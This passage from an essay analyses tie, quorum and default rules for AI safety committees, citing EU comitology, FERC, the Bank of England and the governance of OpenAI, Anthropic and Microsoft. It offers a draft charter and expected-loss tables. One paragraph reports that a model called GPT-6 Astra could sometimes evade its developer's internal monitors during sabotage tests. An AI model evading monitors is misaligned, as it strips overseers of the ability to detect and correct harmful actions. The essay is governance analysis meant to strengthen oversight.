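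Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Spain, Poland and Sweden among the supporters and Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg among the opponents. Germany, France and Italy abstained. Those three countries have almost half the EU's population, so neither side could reach 65% without at least one of them. By abstaining, they left the decision to the Commission, which had made the proposal.

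The exception for health and safety therefore delayed the renewal by about five weeks but did not prevent it. This outcome seems to be common. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the appeal committee reached no opinion on any of the 12 health and consumer policy measures it considered in 2018, and the Commission adopted 11 of them. A drafter who provides for an appeal should therefore check what a tie does at the last stage, because members who want that result can wait for it.

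Under the EU regulation, if the chair collects votes in writing, a country that neither objects nor expressly abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. On a safety committee of five, the same rule would turn one yes, two noes and two missing replies into a 3–2 approval. Under the general EU rule, any one country can stop the written vote and force a meeting, but the law on novel foods requires a request from a simple majority or a decision by the chair. A safety committee that votes by email should let any member call a meeting and should not count silence as a yes.

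### Ties over withdrawing a model

Once a model is in use, members who want to withdraw it need a majority, so a tie leaves it available. The EU regulation works the same way for certain urgent measures to protect farm markets or the EU's finances. The Commission can adopt these measures before the appeal committee votes. It must repeal a measure if the committee votes against it, but the measure stays in force if the committee reaches no opinion.

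In medical research, a research ethics board decides whether a trial may begin. US federal rules require approval by a majority of the members present, so a trial cannot start after a tied vote. A separate data monitoring committee reviews the results during the trial and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor normally makes the final decision, so if the committee cannot agree on its advice, the trial usually continues.

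Trials have other protections that make this default less dangerous. An ethics board's approval of a riskier study lasts at most a year. If the board has not renewed it by then, the research generally has to stop, except for treatment that existing patients need. Monitoring committees often also have statistical limits, set before the trial begins, for when the results are bad enough to consider stopping.

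An AI company could adopt both ideas. Its committee's approval of a model could expire after six months, so a tied renewal vote would withdraw the model. The charter could also require the company to switch off the relevant function after any of a list of events, such as a confirmed use of the model in a serious cyberattack, unless a majority votes to keep it on.

Withdrawing a model on a tie can be the worse choice, because customers may depend on it. Let D again be the harm from holding back a safe model before launch. Suppose withdrawing a safe model from existing customers does harm of 3D, and leaving an unsafe one in use does harm of 50D. The break-even probability is then 3/53, or about 5.7%, compared with 2% before launch. If the risk is 5%, a tie should therefore block a launch but should not withdraw a model already in use.

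Switching off one function may cause a much smaller loss than withdrawing the whole model. If that loss is 0.5D and the switch-off prevents the same harm, the break-even probability is about 1%, so the function should be switched off after a tie. The charter can therefore set one default for withdrawing a whole model and a more cautious one for restricting part of it.

### Limited access, short holds and extra safeguards

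A committee can also choose an option between full launch and refusal, such as a short hold. FERC can suspend a price change for up to five months while it holds a hearing. If the hearing outlasts the suspension, the change takes effect, but FERC can make the utility keep accounts and later refund any unjustified increase with interest. A company cannot reverse the damage from a cyberattack in this way, so a hold on a dangerous model should not end in automatic permission.

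FERC needs a majority to order a suspension, so the two commissioners who wanted a hearing on New England's prices could not get one. A short hold therefore helps a tied committee only if it starts automatically or fewer than a majority can order it, as with the two-member halt described earlier.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra and added extra safeguards when it launched the model in September 2026, though there is no public sign that a split vote led to this. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, a limited set of organizations in the company's Daybreak Access program received the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days, without the strongest cybersecurity functions. OpenAI also monitored the model for misaligned behavior whenever outside users had it operate tools, and trained it to be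 able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

Extra safeguards can resolve a split only if the members who object believe the safeguards work. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to do certain sabotage tasks. A member who knew this could reasonably reject monitoring as a substitute for more tests. Limiting access reduces the reliance on monitors because fewer people can misuse the model, but a limited-access stage that lasts only a few days may end before any serious problem appears.

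The table compares these options for a model that has a 5% chance of being unsafe, given a tied vote, on the assumption that limited access reduces the harm from an unsafe model from 50D to 1D. The loss from keeping a safe model at limited access is 0.6D if the limit is permanent and 0.3D if it lasts for a trial period.

| What the company does after the tie | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Releases the model to everyone | 2.5D |
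| Keeps the model unreleased | 0.95D |
| Gives limited access and never widens it | 0.62D |
| Gives limited access, then widens it unless the trial finds a danger; trial catches 80% of unsafe models | 0.84D |
| Does the same; trial catches 95% of unsafe models | 0.46D |

In every row, limited access is better than keeping the model unreleased. But widening access automatically after the trial is better than leaving it limited only if the trial catches more than about 89% of unsafe models, and few companies will know that their trials are that good. A committee should therefore have to vote before the company widens access. Otherwise, the end of the trial becomes another deadline at which the lack of a decision counts as approval.

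### Voting on three options

Adding a middle option can leave a committee without a majority even when it has an odd number of members. In August 2025, the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's main interest rate, split three ways. Four wanted to keep the rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it by a quarter of a percentage point, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it by half a point. For the first time, the committee had to vote again. Taylor switched to the smaller cut, which passed 5–4.

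If members had voted on each option separately and supported only their first choice, all three motions would have failed. The rate would probably have stayed at 4.25%, although five of the nine wanted to cut it. If they had first voted on whether to cut the rate at all, the motion would have passed 5–4, leaving only the size of the cut to settle.

On a safety committee, the order of votes could decide the whole result. Suppose five members rank three options as follows:

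| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Public launch | Limited access | No release |
| Two | Limited access | No release | Public launch |
| One | No release | Public launch | Limited access |

The last member might prefer a public launch to limited access because outside researchers could then examine the model. If the committee compares two options at a time, public launch beats limited access 3–2, limited access beats no release 4–1, and no release beats public launch 3–2. The winner of the first vote always loses the second, so a chair who sets the order can choose the result by holding their preferred option until the second vote.

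A different ballot would avoid this. Each member could name the widest release they would accept, and the company could release the model as widely as a majority accepts. Suppose that on a committee of four, two members would accept a public launch, one would accept only limited access and one would accept no release. Public launch has two votes, but limited access has three, because members who accept a public launch also count as accepting limited access. The same method would have produced the Bank of England's quarter-point cut in the first round.

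The ballot does not suit someone like the fifth member in the table, who would accept a public launch but not limited access. It also cannot break the tie if two members of a committee of four would accept a public launch and the other two would reject any release, so the default still has to settle that split.

### An interim rule with an expiry date

A charter could combine these ideas in a rule for the period after a tie:

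> If the Committee ties on a release, the model stays unreleased. Within seven days, each member shall state the widest release they would accept. The Company may release the model as widely as a majority of all members accepts. A limited release under this rule ends after 60 days. The Committee shall vote at least seven days before then on whether to extend or widen it. A tied vote, a missed vote or a member's silence does not extend or widen the release. If the Committee ties on withdrawing a model, the Company shall switch off the function in dispute and test it for 30 days. The function stays off until the Committee votes to restore it.

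The 60-day limit gives unsure members a reason to accept a limited release, because access will end unless a majority votes to continue it. The company should tell its first customers about the end date so they don't build products that depend on permanent access.

The last paragraph of the rule lets two members of a committee of four keep a function switched off indefinitely. If the risk is still 5% after the tests, keeping the function off is the better default as long as losing it for good costs less than about 2.6D. If customers depend on the function so much that losing it would cost more, the company could instead let it return after 30 days unless the committee votes to keep it off. If the chair has a casting vote on withdrawals, the paragraph is needed only when nobody is able to use that vote.

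An expiry date makes the committee vote again but doesn't guarantee agreement. The EU had already tried a temporary approval for glyphosate. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports that the appeal committee reached no opinion on a one-year extension in November 2022, and the Commission went ahead with it. The EU's food safety agency finished its assessment during that year, yet the governments still failed to reach an opinion in 2023. A safety committee can make agreement more likely by asking each member, before the 60 days begin, to name a test result that would change their vote, so that the company knows which tests to run first.

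## Testing a draft rule and reading a published one

Clauses that work separately can contradict each other in the same charter. A drafter can find many of these conflicts by writing out the whole rule, imagining some awkward meetings and working out what the company would be allowed to do after each one. An outsider can test a published rule the same way if the company has published the terms that decide those cases.

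### A complete clause for five members

The following rule combines earlier suggestions for a committee with five seats.

> 1. The Company may release a Covered Model only if at least three members of the Committee vote to approve the release.
> 2. The Committee has five seats. Three members make a quorum, and a member who attends counts towards it whether or not they vote.
> 3. A member with a personal or financial interest in a decision shall declare it and leave the meeting for that item. A member who has left does not count towards the quorum.
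> 4. A tied vote neither approves nor refuses a release, and nobody has a second vote on a release. After a tie, the Company shall keep its test team in place until the Committee votes again.
> 5. The Company shall give the Committee a full safety report before each release, and the Committee shall vote within 21 days. The model stays unreleased until the Committee votes or the 21 days end. If the Committee does not vote in time, paragraph 1 applies as it would after a tie. The Company may resubmit the release with new evidence.
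> 6. Each approval shall list the findings that would undo it. If one appears before the release, the approval lapses. If one appears afterwards, the Company shall tell the Committee within two days, and the chair shall call a vote on withdrawing the model.
> 7. Any two members may also propose withdrawing a model. The Company shall withdraw it if more members vote for the proposal than against it. If the votes are equal, the chair has a casting vote, or the named deputy does if the chair is absent or has left the meeting. The Company shall switch off the function in dispute until the Committee votes.
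> 8. The minutes shall record each member's vote and reasons, each absence and recusal, and every item that the Company withdraws before a vote.
> 9. The board may change this rule, including the number of seats, only if four members of the Committee agree. A change does not apply to a release that the Company has already submitted, and a member who joins after the submission does not vote on it.

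Paragraph 7 makes withdrawal a duty of the company because Delaware's statute does not provide for a committee to act by less than a majority of the directors present. Paragraph 9 lets any two members block a change, which protects the rule from managers who want to weaken it but also makes it harder to strengthen.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Paragraph 6 of the draft builds on this practice so that, if one of those conditions occurs, the committee doesn't need a majority to reopen its decision.

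### Eight meetings and one changed sentence

The table shows the outcome under the rule in eight situations. The last column shows the outcome if paragraph 1 is replaced with "The Company may release a Covered Model unless at least three members of the Committee vote to refuse the release" and nothing else changes.

| Situation | Paragraph 1 as drafted | Paragraph 1 changed |
|---|---|---|
| All five vote, 3–2 for release | Model ships | Model ships |
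| One member recuses and the others split 2–2 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
| Two members abstain and the others vote 2–1 for release | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
| Only two members attend, so there is no quorum | Model stays unreleased | Model ships after 21 days |
| The chair is away and the others split 2–2 | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
| The 21 days end while members wait for more data | Model stays unreleased | Model ships |
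| A listed finding appears after approval but before launch | Approval lapses and model stays unreleased | Model ships, because the company did not need the approval |
| Four members split 2–2 on withdrawing a released model, with the chair in favor | Company withdraws the model | Company withdraws the model |

Six of the eight results flip. The first stays the same because one side always reaches three votes when all five members vote. The last stays the same because paragraph 7 governs withdrawals under both versions. The seventh is the easiest to overlook, because a drafter who switched from approval to refusal might keep paragraph 6 and believe that new evidence still stopped a launch.

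If each member attends 90% of the time and is right 80% of the time, the two versions give different results on about 9% of models. Let D be the harm from holding back a safe model. With the same 5% risk and 50-to-1 stakes as before, the expected loss per model is 0.24D as drafted and 0.39D with the change.

Other changes have smaller effects. If paragraph 1 required more yes votes than no votes instead of three approvals, the result would change only for the 2–1 vote with two abstentions.

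Testing can also expose a mistake in the draft itself. Suppose two members propose withdrawing a model, a third recuses, and the two proposers then skip the meeting. The remaining two members are not a quorum, so they can't reject the proposal, and the function stays off as long as the proposers stay away. Adding one sentence fixes this: "A proposal to withdraw a model lapses if neither of the members who made it attends the meeting called to vote on it." If one of them attends, the committee has a quorum.

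### What three developers' frameworks leave open

When reading a published rule, it helps to check first whether the committee's decisions bind the company. If managers may ignore the committee, they can launch a model after a 2–2 vote whatever the tie rule is. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats how the board should make decisions, and whether they should be binding, as one of five design choices, alongside the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources. The paper sets out options for designers to compare rather than a finished voting clause.

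Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to approve a recommendation they receive with the test results. The recommendation must include the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely.

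This is an approval rule, so officers who are divided have presumably not approved anything. But the framework has no rule for disagreements, and the most senior officer's view may prevail. An officer with doubts could also be away, leaving the decision to a delegate who has none. A company could prevent this by naming delegates in advance.

Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This could work as an automatic halt, but the framework doesn't specify who makes that finding, so officers who disagreed about whether a risk was manageable would also disagree about whether the pause applied. They would have little basis for judging loss of control and harmful manipulation, because the company was still developing its methods for assessing those risks.

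OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document has no tie or quorum rule for the SSC, but it brings in a second board. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU, oversee these risks for EU purposes.

OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to both boards "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. If the SSC split 2–2 over a change that loosened a safeguard, that wording would not stop the change. The committee's separate approval right might, depending on the unpublished contract. The framework also has no rule for a change that one board accepts and the other opposes.

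OpenAI comes closer to a tie rule in how it treats evidence. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a new capability threshold, it has treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. If two evaluators disagreed about a borderline result, this approach would give the model the more cautious classification. But OpenAI describes this as something it has done, without promising to do it again, and the classification affects which safeguards a model needs, not who decides on its release.

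| Developer | Who decides on a release | Approve or halt | Rule for a tie or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision | Chief executive approves; the SSC can halt and may also have to approve | The Safety Advisory Group's chair settles that group's decisions; none published for the SSC |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve | None in the policy for the two officers |
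| Microsoft | Executive Officers or their delegates | Approve | None in the framework |

All three companies leave the first decision to executives, and none of their frameworks sets a quorum. A quorum doesn't matter if one person decides, but without one, a reader of Microsoft's framework can't tell whether one officer may approve a release while the others are away.

### What Anthropic's filings add

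Company filings can reveal more about voting than a safety framework does, because investors want to know who would win a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading on November 19, describes two bodies with special voting rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control one share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

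Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make directors answerable to someone besides stockholders. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation consider the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no if the company's commercial interests conflicted with its commitment to safety.

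*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October 2026, under the certificate of incorporation then in force. The Trust filled four of the seven seats, but one of those four had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the board could split evenly. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

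If the six directors had split that way, Amodei's side would have won, even though the Trust had the right to elect a majority. With the seventh seat filled, the Trust's directors would have won 4–3. The S-1 describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

The vacancy could have affected a model when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires approval from both the board and the Trust. The chief executive would have helped make the original decision and could then have broken a 3–3 tie on the board in favor of it.

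The Trust would still have had to agree, but it could have tied too. In late October it had four trustees and one empty seat (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any rule for a 2–2 split would be in the trust agreement, which was not public, according to loops.

loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the share offering, so anyone relying on the chief executive's tie-break should check it against the current certificate. A drafter can learn from the October arrangement either way. A right to appoint the majority of a board is worth much less while a seat is empty and the other side holds the casting vote.

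The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 27, names two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If a committee of two votes on releases, the wording of the motion matters far more than it does with five members, because every disagreement is a tie:

| Committee of two, each right 80% of the time | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Expected loss per model |
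|---|---|---|---|
| Release needs the committee's approval | 64% | 4% | 0.44D |
| Release goes ahead unless the committee halts it | 96% | 36% | 0.94D |

The members would disagree on about a third of models, and the halt rule would release all of those. A two-member committee that can only halt releases is therefore a weak safeguard, even if both members are well qualified.

Anthropic has disclosed one deadlock rule, although it applies to stockholder votes rather than decisions about models. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public stockholders' votes. For example, if public stockholders vote 60–40 for a proposal, the founders' 50.1% also splits 60–40, and the proposal passes by the same margin.

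This default passes the decision to the public stockholders without favoring yes or no, which works because they are voting on the same proposal anyway. A safety committee could copy it only if a second group had seen the same evidence. That group could be a panel of outside evaluators who had tested the model and recorded their own votes.

The role of the employees' shares is less clear. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that a special class of employee stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The S-1 describes a class for employees that votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the employees' votes work less as a casting vote than as additional votes the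 founders need to overrule the Trust, whether or not there is a tie.

### Signs that a rule is failing

A rule with no gaps can still fail if difficult cases never reach a vote. Managers who expect to lose 3–2 may take a release off the agenda and bring it back when one of its opponents is traveling. But a company should also withdraw a release when its own tests find a fault, so a withdrawal proves little unless you know what changed before the item returned. New safeguards or test results are a good reason to hold a vote later, whereas bringing the same model to a different set of members suggests that somebody was waiting for a better vote.

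Reclassification is harder to notice because committee members may never hear about the launch. A manager might call a model a research preview, a minor update or an internal tool. The testimony about the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft concerned this kind of problem. A simple check is to compare the company's launches with the committee's agendas every three months. If the company launched 12 models or major updates and submitted seven, it should be able to give a written reason for each of the other five.

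Changes in membership can turn a losing side into a winning one. If three of five members oppose a release, managers who can add two seats and fill them with supporters will win 4–3. If the committee grows to seven but the rule still requires only three approvals, the two existing supporters need just one more. Paragraph 9 of the draft blocks both moves by requiring four members to agree to new seats and by barring new members from voting on releases the company has already submitted.

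Adding a member is suspicious when somebody creates the seat, or changes who may fill it, after the dispute has begun. Filling the Trust's vacant seat on Anthropic's board would not be a bad sign, because it would give the Trust's directors the majority that the structure was supposed to provide.

Removing a member can have the same effect as adding one. The Trust can remove the directors it elects, so it could replace one whose vote it disliked. According to KSL, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the co-founders' special share is gone. That should make it slower to change a majority through elections.

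Members may also lose their seats after winning a vote. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman left the board when he returned. They had enough votes, but a voting rule could not make employees and investors accept the result.

Unrecorded dissent is the hardest sign to detect, but a long run of unanimous votes is one clue to it. If five members judge independently and each is right 95% of the time, they all approve a safe model 77% of the time. The chance that they all approve 20 safe models in a row is about 0.6%. If each is right only 80% of the time, they all approve a safe model about a third of the time.

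Members who have discussed the same evidence may honestly agree, so a run of unanimous votes doesn't prove that anybody hid an objection. The committee can learn more by having each member write down a provisional vote before the discussion and keeping it with the final one. If members often start divided 3–2 and always finish 5–0, either the discussions are changing their minds or some of them have decided that objecting isn't worth the trouble.

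### Whether to publish the votes

As the SSC's case showed, outsiders can't check whether a company followed its rule unless they know both the rule and the result. If a company has promised that ties block releases, publishing the vote count would expose a broken promise, and knowing that the count will be published might deter the company from breaking it.

One reason for confidentiality is security, because a member's reasons may describe an attack that the model makes easier or a weakness in its safeguards. Members may also speak more freely in private, and a known objector could face pressure from colleagues whose pay depends on the launch. If the company is listed, investors might sell its shares on news that two of five members thought its main product was unsafe. Managers who feared that reaction could push for unanimity before the vote, making the published count less informative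 than the private one it replaced.

None of these arguments applies to the rule itself. Knowing a company's quorum or tie clause does not help an attacker or a competitor, so the company has little reason to keep it secret. loops argues similarly that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models, and that Anthropic should publish its trust agreement and a related voting agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft already promise to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. If they put their voting rules in those documents, the promise would cover material changes to the rules too.

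Each year, a company could publish how many releases it submitted to the committee, how many the committee approved, refused or left undecided, and how many the company withdrew or treated as outside the committee's scope. It could give the full minutes to a regulator. Publishing only totals keeps the reasons for each vote private, but it may not keep the votes anonymous. If a company submits only three major models a year, readers may guess which one divided the committee, and if one member is a known skeptic, readers can probably tell who dissented from a 4–1 count.

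A company with that problem could wait a year after each vote and then report the result only as approved, refused or undecided, without the counts. Outsiders most need to see the undecided cases, because in those the default determined what happened to the model. They could then compare each undecided case with the published rule and the launch date.
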